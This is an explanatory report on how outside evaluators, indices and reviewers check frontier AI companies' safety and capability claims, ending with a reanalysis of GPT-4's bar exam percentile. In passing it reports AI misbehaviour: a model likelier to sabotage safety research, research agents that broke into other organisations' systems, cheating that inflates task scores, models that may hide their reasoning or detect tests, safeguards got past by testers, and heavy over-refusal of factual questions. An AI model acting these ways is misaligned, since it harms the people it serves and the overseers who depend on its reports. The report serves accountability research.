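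Simula's sharpest criticism is that Anthropic put a reassuring headline on safety results that had got worse. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, had found that Mythos 5 was about seven times as likely as older models to sabotage safety research it was supposed to help with. The model and its safeguards also did worse at blocking prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the model reads, and at handling conversations about self-harm. Anthropic disclosed all of this, but Simula's team called the headline the clearest sign that the card made the model look better than the evidence did.

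The criticism of the headline is fair, but Simula's article has a similar fault. The article gives only the ratio, and "seven times as likely" could mean a rise from 0.1% to 0.7% or from 10% to 70%.

Simula also objected to a safeguard that reduced the model's performance on some advanced tasks without telling users. The objection probably refers to what Anthropic calls its "frontier LLM development safeguards". Anthropic revised its description of these safeguards two days after publishing the card. Hidden safeguards make outside checking much harder, because an outsider who gets a lower score than the company cannot tell whether the company exaggerated, her own elicitation was poor, or the safeguard had switched on.

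According to the same analysis, Anthropic disclosed more than OpenAI or Google about contamination and how its models compared with competitors', although it had stopped giving some details about contamination. OpenAI's documents on GPT-5.5 recorded similar safety regressions. Anthropic was the only subject of a critical report partly because it had published more for critics to read. Reed and colleagues had to exclude some companies from their study because those companies had published too little to score. Meta said it had tested Llama 4 for biological and cyber risks but did not publish the results.

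Companies have a bad incentive to publish less, since that is the easiest way to avoid a damaging review. Critics can reduce the problem by asking every company the same question. A reviewer who faults Anthropic for a safety regression could also list the rivals that have not said whether they tested for it, and treat that omission as worse than the regression.

### Thirteen companies on one scale

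*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scores 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no questions about what they disclose, covering how each company built its flagship model, the model itself, and what happens after release. Undisclosed information scores zero, so the index records what companies leave out as well as what they report. Two team members answered each of the 1,300 questions separately and agreed on 89.4% of them. The companies could then respond, which raised the average score by almost ten points.

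The final average was 41 out of 100. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's three editions, while xAI and the image company Midjourney scored 14. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were all in the middle. The scores for some of the main subjects show how differently companies choose what to disclose:

| | Anthropic | Google | IBM | Meta | OpenAI | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acquiring training data | 25% | 33% | 100% | 33% | 8% | 0% |
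| Computing power | 0% | 11% | 100% | 22% | 0% | 11% |
| Basic facts about the model | 25% | 0% | 100% | 75% | 0% | 0% |
| Capabilities | 25% | 25% | 75% | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| Risks | 60% | 20% | 100% | 20% | 60% | 0% |
| Safeguards in the model | 80% | 40% | 80% | 0% | 80% | 0% |

Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed a fair amount about risks and safeguards but very little about how they built their models. Meta did roughly the reverse. Only IBM and AI21 Labs published the code and prompts an outsider would need to repeat their capability tests. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests, so readers could not tell how much the overlap had inflated the scores.

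Commercial secrecy explains some of the omissions. Copyright owners have sued several developers over training data, and companies may see their computing resources as an advantage over rivals. IBM's score shows that a company can answer nearly every question, but IBM had far less to protect than OpenAI. It was describing Granite, a family of models well behind the frontier, and put the total cost of one of them at about $10 million. Secrecy is a weaker excuse for withholding details of safety tests, because a competitor would gain little from, for example, the prompts used to test how a model responds to suicidal users.

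The 17-point fall from the previous year's average of 58 is poor evidence that companies became more secretive, because the questions changed and fewer companies cooperated. Wan and colleagues kept only nine of the old questions unchanged, wrote 55 new ones and made several others stricter. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the project's own summary, reports that 30% of the companies the team contacted agreed to submit a report, compared with 74% in 2024. The team had to compile Anthropic's report itself, and companies that prepared their own tended to score higher. Some companies did disclose less, however. AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power and energy behind its model in 2024 but not in 2025.

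Wan and colleagues (2026) published the index in a peer-reviewed journal, *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*. Most of the documents it scores have not been peer reviewed.

A different scale can produce a very different ranking. *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) used three language models to search public documents and vote on whether each subject on a list was covered in detail, mentioned or absent. It gave most weight to safety. xAI scored about 80%, level with Anthropic and among the best of all providers, although the models assessed were newer than the one in the index. Much of the gap comes from what each scale gives credit for. The Atlas rewards a detailed passage on, say, attempts to get around a company's safeguards, while the index often requires the specific facts or code needed to check it. The Atlas can therefore show whether a company discusses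 a risk, but the index is a better guide to whether to believe the company.

### Scores without their settings

Even a plain benchmark score is hard to interpret without the conditions of the test. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) collected nearly 102,000 published results for 5,816 AI models and checked whether each came with basic settings such as the prompt, the maximum answer length and the temperature, which controls how random the model's output is. At least one setting was missing for 96.5% of the results. Where a developer and an outside group had reported the same result, outsiders supplied these details 16.6% of the time and developers never did.

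For 98.2% of the combinations of model and benchmark, only one party had published a score. Where several organisations had, their scores differed by more than the study's 5% threshold in 51.9% of cases. Different prompts can easily produce different scores, so these gaps don't mean that anyone was cheating. But when the settings are missing, a reader who finds two scores for the same model can't tell which one to use.

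Reports on safety tests also tend to leave out who did the testing and on what terms. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) scored 20 evaluation reports from 2023 to 2025 on nine features, giving 0 for no information, 1 for a little and 2 for a full account. The average score was 0.86. Reports did fairly well on limitations (1.30) and on what the testers set out to measure (1.25). They did badly on the testers' access and resources (0.35), and worst on integrity (0.15), which covers how the company chose the testers, who paid them and whether they had conflicts of interest. Only four reports mentioned any peer review or quality control before publication.

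The sample included reports from METR, Apollo Research and the British government's institute, and all of them scored zero on integrity. Readers who turn to outside testers because they distrust the company therefore have little information for judging the testers' independence. Staufer and colleagues scored only what the reports disclosed, so a zero does not mean that a tester had a conflict of interest.

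Safety claims may be harder to check than other claims. Mahule's *From Claims to Compliance*, presented at ICML in 2026, examined 412 claims about safety, alignment and evaluation from 68 model cards on Hugging Face and 24 reports from HELM, a Stanford project that runs many models through the same tests. Overall, 38.1% of the claims had good support and 20.1% had none. For safety claims alone, the figures were 26.3% and 28.1%. Hugging Face hosts cards from developers of every size, so these percentages do not describe the long system cards of frontier labs, which have far more room for evidence.

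These studies all find that important details are missing, but they are less independent than they look. Anka Reuel worked on both *Audit Cards* and *Evaluation Cards*, and Michael Riegler, who led Simula's analysis, also worked on *Evaluation Cards*. Rishi Bommasani helped produce both STREAM and the Transparency Index. By Goldman's reasoning, their agreement should count for less than agreement among researchers who had never worked together. This doesn't apply to simpler findings, such as whether a report includes a sample question, because anyone can check the report.

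### Changes to the thresholds

When a company says that a model is below a threshold, readers also need to know whether the threshold has changed. Companies set these thresholds in safety frameworks that they revise from time to time, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) compared successive versions of these frameworks and asked whether a reader could learn about each important change from the company's own account of the revision.

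Zhu collected the frameworks of 12 developers and traced 710 commitments through 12 revisions. Companies had published some account of what they changed in eight of those revisions, which contained 392 important changes. The accounts omitted 30% of these changes and described another 34% only vaguely, for example by announcing that safeguard requirements had become less prescriptive without saying which ones. Readers could properly identify about a third of the changes from the accounts. xAI published no account of any of its four revisions.

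Companies more often left out unflattering changes. Readers could not properly identify 70% of the changes that weakened, removed or relocated a commitment, compared with 52% of those that strengthened one. For instance, Google DeepMind's threshold for AI research originally referred to substantially accelerating progress from its 2020–2024 pace, and gave a doubling as an example. The new version dropped the example and replaced the dates with "historical rates", while the announcement described the company's capability levels as "sharpened".

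Zhu also found that 75% of the changes to existing commitments weakened, removed or relocated them. That share falls to 48% when the 173 new commitments are included. These counts don't show which commitments matter most.

Anthropic has the best record of publishing marked-up copies, which show every edit. It did so for five of its seven revisions, but not for the largest, the move to version 3.0, which had 86 important changes. The company explained at length why it was loosening commitments that had applied regardless of what other developers did, but it never mentioned that it had dropped a promise to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards.

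The study's main weakness is that only Zhu coded the changes by hand. Language models made by Anthropic, one of the companies under study, did the first round of coding and all the reliability checks. They agreed well on what had changed but much less on whether the company had announced it clearly. Zhu published the data, so other researchers can redo the coding. Companies could easily list every changed commitment and say whether it became stronger or weaker. California already requires them to justify important changes, but a company can explain the general aim of a revision without listing what it contains.

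### Three levels of disclosure

Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims*, argue that the problem is worst where it matters most. In most of machine learning, researchers expect more openness as a claim becomes more important. In frontier AI safety, they think, the opposite often happens, and they call this an "evidential inversion":

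| Type of claim | Consequences | Can outsiders reproduce it? |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on a standard image test | Low to moderate | Mostly |
| Score on a general knowledge benchmark | Moderate | Partly |
| Success rate on a safety benchmark | High | Hardly |
| Testers found no dangerous help with weapons | Very high | Almost never |
| The model's overall risk is acceptable | Shapes government policy | Practically never |

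The first two claims only describe a result, while the other three also judge whether the result is good enough. Someone who repeats a test can confirm the result, but she can confirm the judgment only if she also knows what the company counted as good enough and why.

The ratings in the table are the authors' judgments rather than measurements, though Mahule's figures fit the pattern. The inversion also has an innocent explanation. Claims about weapons have serious consequences because the subject is dangerous, and the same danger is a reason not to publish the tests. Nobody needs to hide an image test. Vishwarupe and colleagues accept that some material has to stay secret, but not that a company should be able to keep the evidence secret and still make the claim at full strength. They propose three levels:

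1. At the public level, which is the default, authors release the prompts, code, scoring rules and exact version of the model, so that anyone can repeat the test. The claim then has the same standing as any other scientific result.
2. If publication would be risky, authors move to the controlled level. They show the material in confidence to a panel or to approved auditors, and publish a summary, the reasons for secrecy and a statement of what the reviewers examined. This supports a strong claim with some qualifications.
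3. The restricted level is for material that authors cannot show even in confidence. They may still describe their experience as background, but they may not use it to argue that a model is below a threshold or ready for release.

Authors would also have to list each safety claim in the paper and state which version of the model they tested and under what conditions. Reviewers could challenge the choice of level, so a company could not declare everything too dangerous to share.

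Anthropic's judgment that Mythos 5.1 has not crossed the threshold for automating AI research is a useful test of the scheme, because the company withheld many of its measures of research speed. If a qualified outsider had examined those measures and published a statement about them, the measures would be at the controlled level and could support the judgment. Otherwise they would be at the restricted level, and Anthropic could say only that its staff did not think the model was close to replacing them, which is a much weaker claim than that the model is below the threshold.

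The second level depends on how much companies are willing to show reviewers. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) notes that complete transcripts of a company's internal tests would help outsiders find faulty methods and misleading results. Because the transcripts could also contain hazardous information, the paper suggests redacting details that are not central to the result, or limiting who can read the riskiest reports.

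The rule would apply mainly to researchers who already accept peer review, because the most important claims are in system cards, which companies do not submit to NeurIPS. People took OpenAI's GPT-4 report seriously without a conference's approval. The rule would reach further if a regulator or a large customer asked for the same thing. Critics might also say that companies would simply stop submitting safety papers to NeurIPS. Vishwarupe and colleagues reply that companies want the legitimacy that peer review brings, and that readers can learn something about a claim from a company's refusal to show its evidence even in confidence.

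Finding reviewers would also be hard. To prevent conflicts of interest, the confidential panel's five to seven members would come from universities and government institutes, and none could review work by anyone they had collaborated with in the past five years. People in the field move so often between universities, companies and government that this rule would exclude many of the best-qualified candidates. The trial version would handle at most five papers a year, while Anthropic alone published five system cards between April and November 2026.

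## What outside evaluators can confirm

How far outsiders can confirm a company's claim depends on what they need to check it, and on whether the company has to provide it:

| Type of claim | Example | What a checker needs |
|---|---|---|
| Ability of a released model | A benchmark score | Paid access and the test settings |
| Ability of a version customers cannot use | Without safeguards, the model gives little help with weapons | Special access from the company |
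| Training, internal use and incidents | No model has escaped its test environment | Internal records, and staff who can speak freely |

In *Who checks what AI can do?*, an article in *Science*, the computer scientist Thorsten Holz argues, much as Vishwarupe and colleagues do, that the most important findings about frontier AI are also the hardest to verify. His example is the recent disclosures by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta that research models had compromised other organisations' systems. Holz credits the companies for reporting this, but writes that outsiders could not discover, reproduce or verify what had happened. That is slightly too strong, because Hugging Face disclosed its own break-in five days before OpenAI publicly took responsibility, although Hugging Face could see only its own side of the attack.

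### Scores that anyone can re-test

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) reports a test of six recent models by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, on tasks from its own work. Staff graded the results by hand against the standard they expect of a colleague. GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 are roughly level on Epoch's index of benchmark scores, but Astra averaged 65% on these tasks and Fable averaged 82%. No model met the standard on any task, though two Claude models did as well as a contractor at analysing a data centre.

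These results suggest that the benchmarks miss much of what an employer needs, but they don't mean that either company misreported a benchmark. Both models were already on sale, so Epoch could test them without asking permission. But the tasks came from a single organisation, and another employer might have ranked the two models differently.

Evaluators also have to decide what counts as success. METR estimates a model's "time horizon", which is roughly how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) reports that METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol was 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. METR considers the higher figure beyond the range its test can measure reliably. A reader who saw only one of these figures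 would learn very little. OpenAI recommends that evaluators state which claim their test was meant to examine.

METR lists 15 reports on models' abilities, dated from March 2023 to September 2026, and marks 12 of them as partnerships with developers. The other three had no company involvement and all cover DeepSeek and Qwen models, whose Chinese developers let anyone download them. Unlike paid access, downloading a model lets an evaluator remove its safeguards and keep a copy that the developer cannot change or withdraw.

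These tests are also exceptions to the complaint in the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) that safety claims rely "entirely" on companies' own evaluations or on vendors they select. The complaint is much more accurate for the leading American models.

### Tests of versions that customers cannot use

Governments have had some of the best access to unreleased models. Britain's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet before Anthropic released it in October 2024. Their report, published four weeks after the release, covered biology, cyberattacks, software development and safeguards. The American team got past the built-in safeguards in most cases using publicly known methods. Both institutes warned that their time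 and resources had been limited.

A government institute has advantages over a nonprofit. It can employ people with security clearances, who may know which information would help someone build a weapon, and it does not depend on AI companies or their investors for money. But governments have interests too. When CAISI reported in September 2025 that DeepSeek's models were less capable and less secure than American ones, the Commerce Secretary, whose department runs CAISI, presented the results as proof of American dominance. Outsiders could check the results by downloading the DeepSeek models and repeating many of the tests.

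Outside evaluators can check much less of the American government's current testing. In September 2026, after a freedom of information request and a lawsuit, the campaign group Protect Democracy obtained 132 pages of records on the federal framework for evaluating frontier models. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, described the framework as only "very partly" revealed. This secrecy is hard to reconcile with advice from a network of government institutes, including those of France and Singapore. In *What information should AI evaluators share?*, published by Canada's industry department (ISED), the network asks evaluators to share enough for others to understand and trust a result.

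Companies can also test each other's models. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's public models, after each had switched off some outer safeguards that would have interfered. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, while OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4. They published the results that August.

Anthropic found that o3 behaved as well as its own models or better, but that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were much more likely to help with harmful requests. OpenAI found that the Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the questions in one test of factual accuracy, so they made few false statements. OpenAI's reasoning models answered more questions and got more of them wrong.

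A rival has the skill to run these tests and little reason to flatter, so Anthropic's praise for o3 is fairly good evidence. The criticism deserves more caution, partly because each company was better at getting good results from its own models than from the other's. The results also came late, after OpenAI had released GPT-5.

Rivals also share interests, such as avoiding strict regulation, and either can end the arrangement. Shortly before the two companies published, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's general access to Claude over an alleged breach of its terms, but promised to keep access open for safety testing.

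### How METR reviewed a risk report

A reviewer of a company's whole safety argument needs more than a model to test. Anthropic argued in its summer 2025 pilot risk report that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 acting on their own in ways that contributed to a later catastrophe. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes in unusual detail how an outsider checked that argument.

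On 20 August Anthropic gave a small METR team the full draft, along with the redacted version it planned to publish. It also shared a critique by its own Alignment Stress-Testing team, sample data from earlier tests, and the evidence behind its decision that Opus 4 was below a threshold for autonomy. METR could question Anthropic's staff in a shared Slack channel.

METR then sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions that its assessment depended on. One was that Anthropic knew of no unusual reason why its test results might mislead. Anthropic answered every item, but METR could not publish the answers. To check them, METR asked to interview employees who had not seen them. Anthropic advertised for volunteers and let METR contact other staff privately, but METR had completed only one interview by the time it published. That employee's account was broadly consistent with the company's, which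 is reassuring but not a thorough check.

METR's questions uncovered a mistake. Anthropic had first answered that its training had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. Such pressure can teach a model to hide what it is thinking. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. METR had to take some other answers on trust, including Anthropic's estimates of how much more computing power had effectively gone into each new model.

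Anthropic redacted technical details of its training methods, data filtering, internal research, and the differences between its models. METR judged the redactions reasonable because the details could help competitors and would have added little for the public. It found that only the computing estimates and some details of how Opus 4.1 differed from Opus 4 mattered to its conclusions. At METR's suggestion, Anthropic added a public description of what it had shared on these points. Readers could not see the figures, but they knew what was missing and that METR had read it. Vishwarupe and colleagues want the same arrangement for evidence too risky to publish.

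METR rated 16 of the report's claims, agreeing with 14 and mostly agreeing with the other two. It accepted that the risk was low but thought Anthropic was too confident that its tests would expose a model that hid bad motives or could tell it was in a test. An earlier draft of METR's review listed six significant problems, and the final version listed three, partly because Anthropic had fixed some. Anthropic replied that it largely agreed with METR and with its own internal reviewers, and that it chose to publish without waiting for consensus.

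METR had signed a nondisclosure agreement, so Anthropic reviewed its text before publication but changed nothing. METR described an informal understanding that Anthropic would check only for confidential information, not approve the conclusions. The arrangement worked because both sides behaved well, but a company determined to deceive its reviewer could probably have done so.

A later review is better evidence that METR is willing to disagree with a company. METR (2026) examined the argument in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report that the catastrophic risk from automated AI research was very low. METR wrote that it would probably have rejected this conclusion if it had seen only the report's evidence. It agreed because of what had emerged since the release of Claude Opus 4.6, including METR's own tests and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any key area of research.

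METR said publicly that Anthropic's evidence was not good enough, which matters for Goldman's test of whether a second opinion adds anything. It also recommended that Anthropic's surveys of its own staff include more people, use finer answer options and frame the questions differently. This advice was relevant because Anthropic later relied most on staff experience in its judgment on Mythos 5.1. However, the evidence that changed METR's mind built up only after customers had the model, so it could not have helped anyone decide whether to release it.

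METR has also piloted a review of several companies at once, published as *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Participants could not veto the report, although some companies had been able to do so with earlier evaluations. But any participant could withdraw without the public knowing, so readers cannot tell whether the companies in the report are a fair sample or the ones with the least to hide. Participants could also redact their non-public information, and METR mentioned redactions only when it thought them highly relevant to its conclusions.

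### An investigation inside OpenAI

Incidents are even harder to check because the evidence is in the company's own logs. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI invited in two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) came out on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's report.

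METR's researchers were originally going to spend two days on OpenAI's premises. After METR raised questions about how OpenAI had put together the data, the company invited them back for two days in early August and two more in the middle of the month. By the end, they had more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 full transcripts of individual agents' actions and reasoning. This was too much for three people to read, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents that they described as often unreliable.

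OpenAI allowed the team to examine events from 26 June to 13 July, but not earlier incidents during training, the later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure, the company's internal investigation or its plans to prevent a repeat. Readers therefore had to rely mainly on OpenAI to explain why it had failed to notice the attack. The company had also hired the security firm CrowdStrike and other advisers to validate its key findings.

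Even so, the outside report added a lot. Forlini (2026) compared the two documents in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. OpenAI's 37-page report was nearly all prose and omitted the instructions its researchers had given the agents. In their 91-page report, METR and Redwood estimated how many agents took part, quoted the agents' reasoning and corrected a common account of their motive. OpenAI's report had material that the outside report lacked, including the company's admission that it took about a week to learn of the breach.

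The two reports do not fully corroborate each other. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says that the outside investigation informed the company's own analysis. METR had not seen OpenAI's report before publication and did not try to confirm its claims.

OpenAI could redact any non-public information from METR's report except the broad scope and terms of the work. It also limited direct quotations of the agents' reasoning to 30, although METR's private version had more than 100. METR stated that OpenAI had removed nothing important to the report's conclusions, apart from what the report explicitly noted.

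METR also changed some wording, emphasis and tone after hearing from the company. In a footnote, it admitted worrying that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, and said this had affected its drafting and redaction decisions. It stood by its substantive conclusions. The admission is evidence of METR's honesty, but it is also direct evidence that a company can influence a report without asking for false statements.

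### What companies change afterwards

METR's pilot review led Anthropic to revise a document, which is easier than changing a model. In *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (2026), Stephen Casper and three colleagues at Harvard's Belfer Center looked for evidence that outside findings lead to more than revised documents. They collected 449 evaluation reports published by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations between March 2023 and August 2026. The reports contained 1,120 distinct findings, of which 211 were unfavourable to an identifiable model or developer and could amount to a credible safety hazard under the companies' own frameworks.

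The team classed 179 of those findings as significant risks and searched for a specific, proportionate response to each. A new safeguard, a change to the model or a restriction on access counted only if the company had publicly documented it and credited the finding. The team found no qualifying response to 154 of the 179 (86%). It documented some uptake in government policy for 40 of the 211 findings, and only one case involved binding action.

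Companies may have dealt with some of the 86% of problems without announcing it, either by fixing a flaw quietly to avoid drawing attackers' attention to it or by releasing a new model that no longer has it. The study is better evidence about accountability than about how many problems were fixed, because outsiders cannot credit a company for a repair they never hear about.

Some companies respond quickly to outside findings. In September 2025 OpenAI said that CAISI had found security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer on a user's behalf. An attacker who combined the flaws could take over that computer about half the time, and OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day of the report. Anthropic said the same month that government testers had led it to restructure part of its safeguards. In both cases, testers had found a clear way to defeat a protection that the company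 already wanted to work. A finding that a company's whole safety argument is too confident has no obvious fix, and acting on it may mean delaying a product.

### Money, careers and contracts

METR does not accept payment from AI companies for its assessments, but it does accept free access and computing credits, and used about $400,000 worth during the Hugging Face investigation. Credits are less tempting than cash because METR needed them to do the work, but a company can still withhold them next time.

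Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, describes a pattern in which billionaires who invest in AI companies also fund charities that support evaluation organisations. Many of these charities belong to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has long funded research on AI risk. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reports that some evaluators have come under attack for their ties to the movement. Staff also move between the AI companies, charities and evaluation organisations. For example, Page Hedley, who runs the standards group Guidelight, previously advised OpenAI on policy and worked at a charity in the movement.

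Bak-Coleman asks how readers would react if the companies were BP and Shell. He also applies METR's own test of whether a reasonable outsider who knew all the details would trust the assessment materially less. Many reasonable people would trust it somewhat less. But he does not identify an evaluation whose result was changed by the ties he documents. The cancer drug studies that Goldman cited are a weak guide, because the drug companies had sponsored that research directly. Donors to AI safety groups also often believe that AI is very dangerous, which could push an evaluator towards alarm as easily as towards reassurance.

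The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations, has written a set of minimum conditions called AEF-1 to deal with these conflicts. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, objects that its employment check misses recent jobs at the company, past consulting work and pending job offers. He also argues that the rules allow donors to hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies, and cannot stop a company from using future access as leverage. Better forms could fix the gaps about jobs and donors. The leverage problem is much harder to fix, and METR's footnote suggests that it is real.

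OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, Epoch AI's mathematics benchmark, and their contract prevented Epoch from revealing this until OpenAI announced its o3 model in December 2024. Some of the mathematicians who wrote the questions did not know who was paying for the benchmark. Epoch later said it should have been more open.

Evaluators also need some secrecy. When they test a model on a company's servers, the company may be able to see their questions and could then train on them or prepare for the next test. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that even honest evaluators are hard to trust fully without adequate privacy protections.

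Short deadlines limit what an honest evaluator can find. The *Financial Times* reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had given some testers only days before a launch, compared with six months for GPT-4. METR had about ten weeks for Anthropic's pilot report but completed only one interview. *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* proposes that companies submit each model at least a week before release and that no evaluator depend on a single funder. A week is enough time to run existing tests, but probably not enough to notice if they are the wrong ones.

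### The September 2026 letter

In September 2026, company leaders began to promise outsiders much more. Dario Amodei called for AI companies to give outside teams "employee-like access" to verify safety practices (Rubio-Licht, 2026, *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*). OpenAI backed the FRONTIER Act, which provides for licensed verification organisations. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceXAI, wanted the leading American and Chinese companies to test one another's models before release.

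More than 100 people replied in an open letter on 18 September. The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026) summarises the mood fairly but makes the demand sound broader than it was. The letter itself, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), calls for access equivalent to that of a company's highly privileged employees, with exceptions for customers' data. It would also let companies temporarily redact reports to protect intellectual property, privacy, security and public safety. Not all the signatories are evaluators. They include Geoffrey Hinton, Stuart Russell and many other professors, and all of them signed in a personal capacity.

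METR's work at OpenAI a month earlier shows how far practice was from the letter's five conditions:

| What the signatories ask for | METR at OpenAI, August 2026 |
|---|---|
| Evaluators have no owners or significant business among frontier labs, take no reward that depends on their findings, and keep full editorial control | No payment, but free credits; OpenAI could redact non-public information |
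| Several organisations with different expertise take part | METR, with one Redwood researcher under contract |
| Methods, findings and terms are public, with narrow and temporary redactions | Terms public; OpenAI's right to redact was broad |
| Companies cannot retaliate, and funding survives bad findings | METR worried about discouraging future invitations |
| Access matches that of highly privileged staff | Six days on site, with data that OpenAI selected and supplied |

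The letter is weaker than some critics would like. It allows companies to pay evaluators as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. Under its terms, evaluators should disclose and mitigate conflicts of interest, but there are no specific rules on former employees or donors with shares in AI companies. Several signatories lead organisations that could be hired for this work, so they have an interest in companies using more evaluators. The signatories accept that embedded evaluators should add to public transparency and wider access for researchers, not replace them.

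Even full access would not settle whether a company's claims are true. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) makes that point in its title and asks how to ensure that the results are useful. An evaluator with full access can still run a bad test, look in the wrong logs or lack the time to read them. Access produces evidence only if evaluators use it to look for a result that would prove the company wrong, and can report that result.

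Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, who signed the letter, told Rubio-Licht that evaluators cannot change companies' behaviour without other tools, such as a requirement that companies fix the problems evaluators find. The Center's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system could protect AI companies more than the public. A company could invite a friendly evaluator, restrict the scope and then cite the evaluation as proof of safety.

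Some proposals would make it harder to present a brief review as a full audit. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) argues that AI gets less rigorous outside scrutiny than consumer products, company accounts or food. It proposes four levels of assurance, from a time-limited audit to continuous checks designed to work even if the company is trying to deceive the auditor. METR's reviews belong near the bottom of that scale, and labeling them with their level would make that clear to readers. The Federation of American Scientists wants an independent clearinghouse to accredit and fund evaluators, which would give companies less control over who checks them. A year earlier, the companies' own association, the Frontier Model Forum (2025), was more cautious, describing how its members use outside assessments "where appropriate".

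The September promises do not yet specify who will decide what is appropriate. A chief executive can offer employee-like access in an essay while the company's lawyers define the scope, the redactions and the grounds for ending the arrangement. Companies could answer most of these objections by publishing their contracts with embedded evaluators.

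## Case studies of reports and claims that outsiders examined

Outsiders can sometimes correct a company without employee-like access. In 2023, one researcher used public exam statistics to examine where a single number in a famous claim about GPT-4 came from. He did more to weaken the claim than twelve reviewers who had the whole report and looked for what OpenAI had left out.

### The GPT-4 report

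On 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, a group of academics downloaded the technical report and its system card, added line numbers as a journal would, and began to review them. *Peer review of GPT-4 technical report and systems card* (Gallifant, Fiske and colleagues, 2024) presents their review, which OpenAI had not requested. The 12 reviewers came from six countries and covered AI, medicine, public health, law, policy, social science and bioethics. Each commented separately, and the group then merged the comments without dropping any.

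The reviewers praised OpenAI for testing the model on many exams and in several languages, writing up the results readably, and attaching a system card longer than the report itself. They also praised it for naming the outsiders who tried to make the model misbehave. They credited the company with a "significant commitment to transparency". That was generous, given how much the report withheld.

The gaps they listed mostly resulted from that secrecy. Without the training data, nobody outside could judge the model's biases or whether OpenAI had really removed personal information. OpenAI had used human ratings to shape the model's answers but did not describe the raters or their instructions. The report gave users little idea of how confident to be in any particular answer, a serious omission for a hospital. It also tested the model on multiple-choice exams, whereas people usually want short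 written answers from a chatbot. OpenAI acknowledged that the outside testers came mainly from Western countries and universities.

The reviewers also noted, from the source files of early drafts, that OpenAI had substantially cut the passages on toxic content before publication. Journal referees rarely see what authors remove. But authors cut material for many reasons, including length, so these cuts are weak evidence of concealment.

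Gallifant and colleagues admitted that they had to rely mainly on OpenAI's own materials. They could not ask for the missing data, which OpenAI never published, and no editor could hold back the report until OpenAI supplied it. Their review appeared on 18 January 2024, ten months after the report and after OpenAI had announced a successor, GPT-4 Turbo.

The review was good at listing what was missing but much less useful as a check on what was there. Its introduction repeats OpenAI's most famous number without testing it and broadens the claim, stating that GPT-4 scored in the top 10% of test takers "across numerous bodies of knowledge". OpenAI had claimed this for a simulated bar exam, and its own results put the model in the bottom half on several other tests, including below the 5th percentile in competitive programming.

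### GPT-4's bar exam score

The Uniform Bar Exam, which most American states use to license lawyers, has a maximum score of 400. OpenAI reported that GPT-4 scored 298, a comfortable pass, and placed that score around the 90th percentile. The previous model, GPT-3.5, had scored near the 10th.

Eric Martínez, a researcher at MIT, examined the claim in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*. He posted a draft in May 2023, within two months of GPT-4's release, and the journal version appeared in March 2024. His main point was that a percentile depends on who else took the exam. He kept the score at 298 and changed the comparison group:

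| Comparison group | Percentile overall | Percentile on the essays |
|---|---|---|
| February candidates in Illinois | About 90th | – |
| July candidates in Illinois | Below 69th | About 48th |
| First-time candidates | About 62nd | About 42nd |
| Candidates who passed | About 48th | About 15th |

Most law graduates first take the bar exam in July. Many February candidates are retaking it after failing in July, and they tend to score much lower. GPT-4 beat about nine in ten February candidates, a group with an unusual number of people who struggle with the exam, but only about six in ten first-time candidates.

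The last two rows of the table are consistent. Everyone who failed scored below 298, so GPT-4 beat all of them. If 73 of every 100 first-time candidates pass, GPT-4 beats the 27 who fail and 48% of the 73 who pass (about 35), for a total of 62. The "62nd percentile" can suggest a clear win, but about half of the new lawyers did better than GPT-4.

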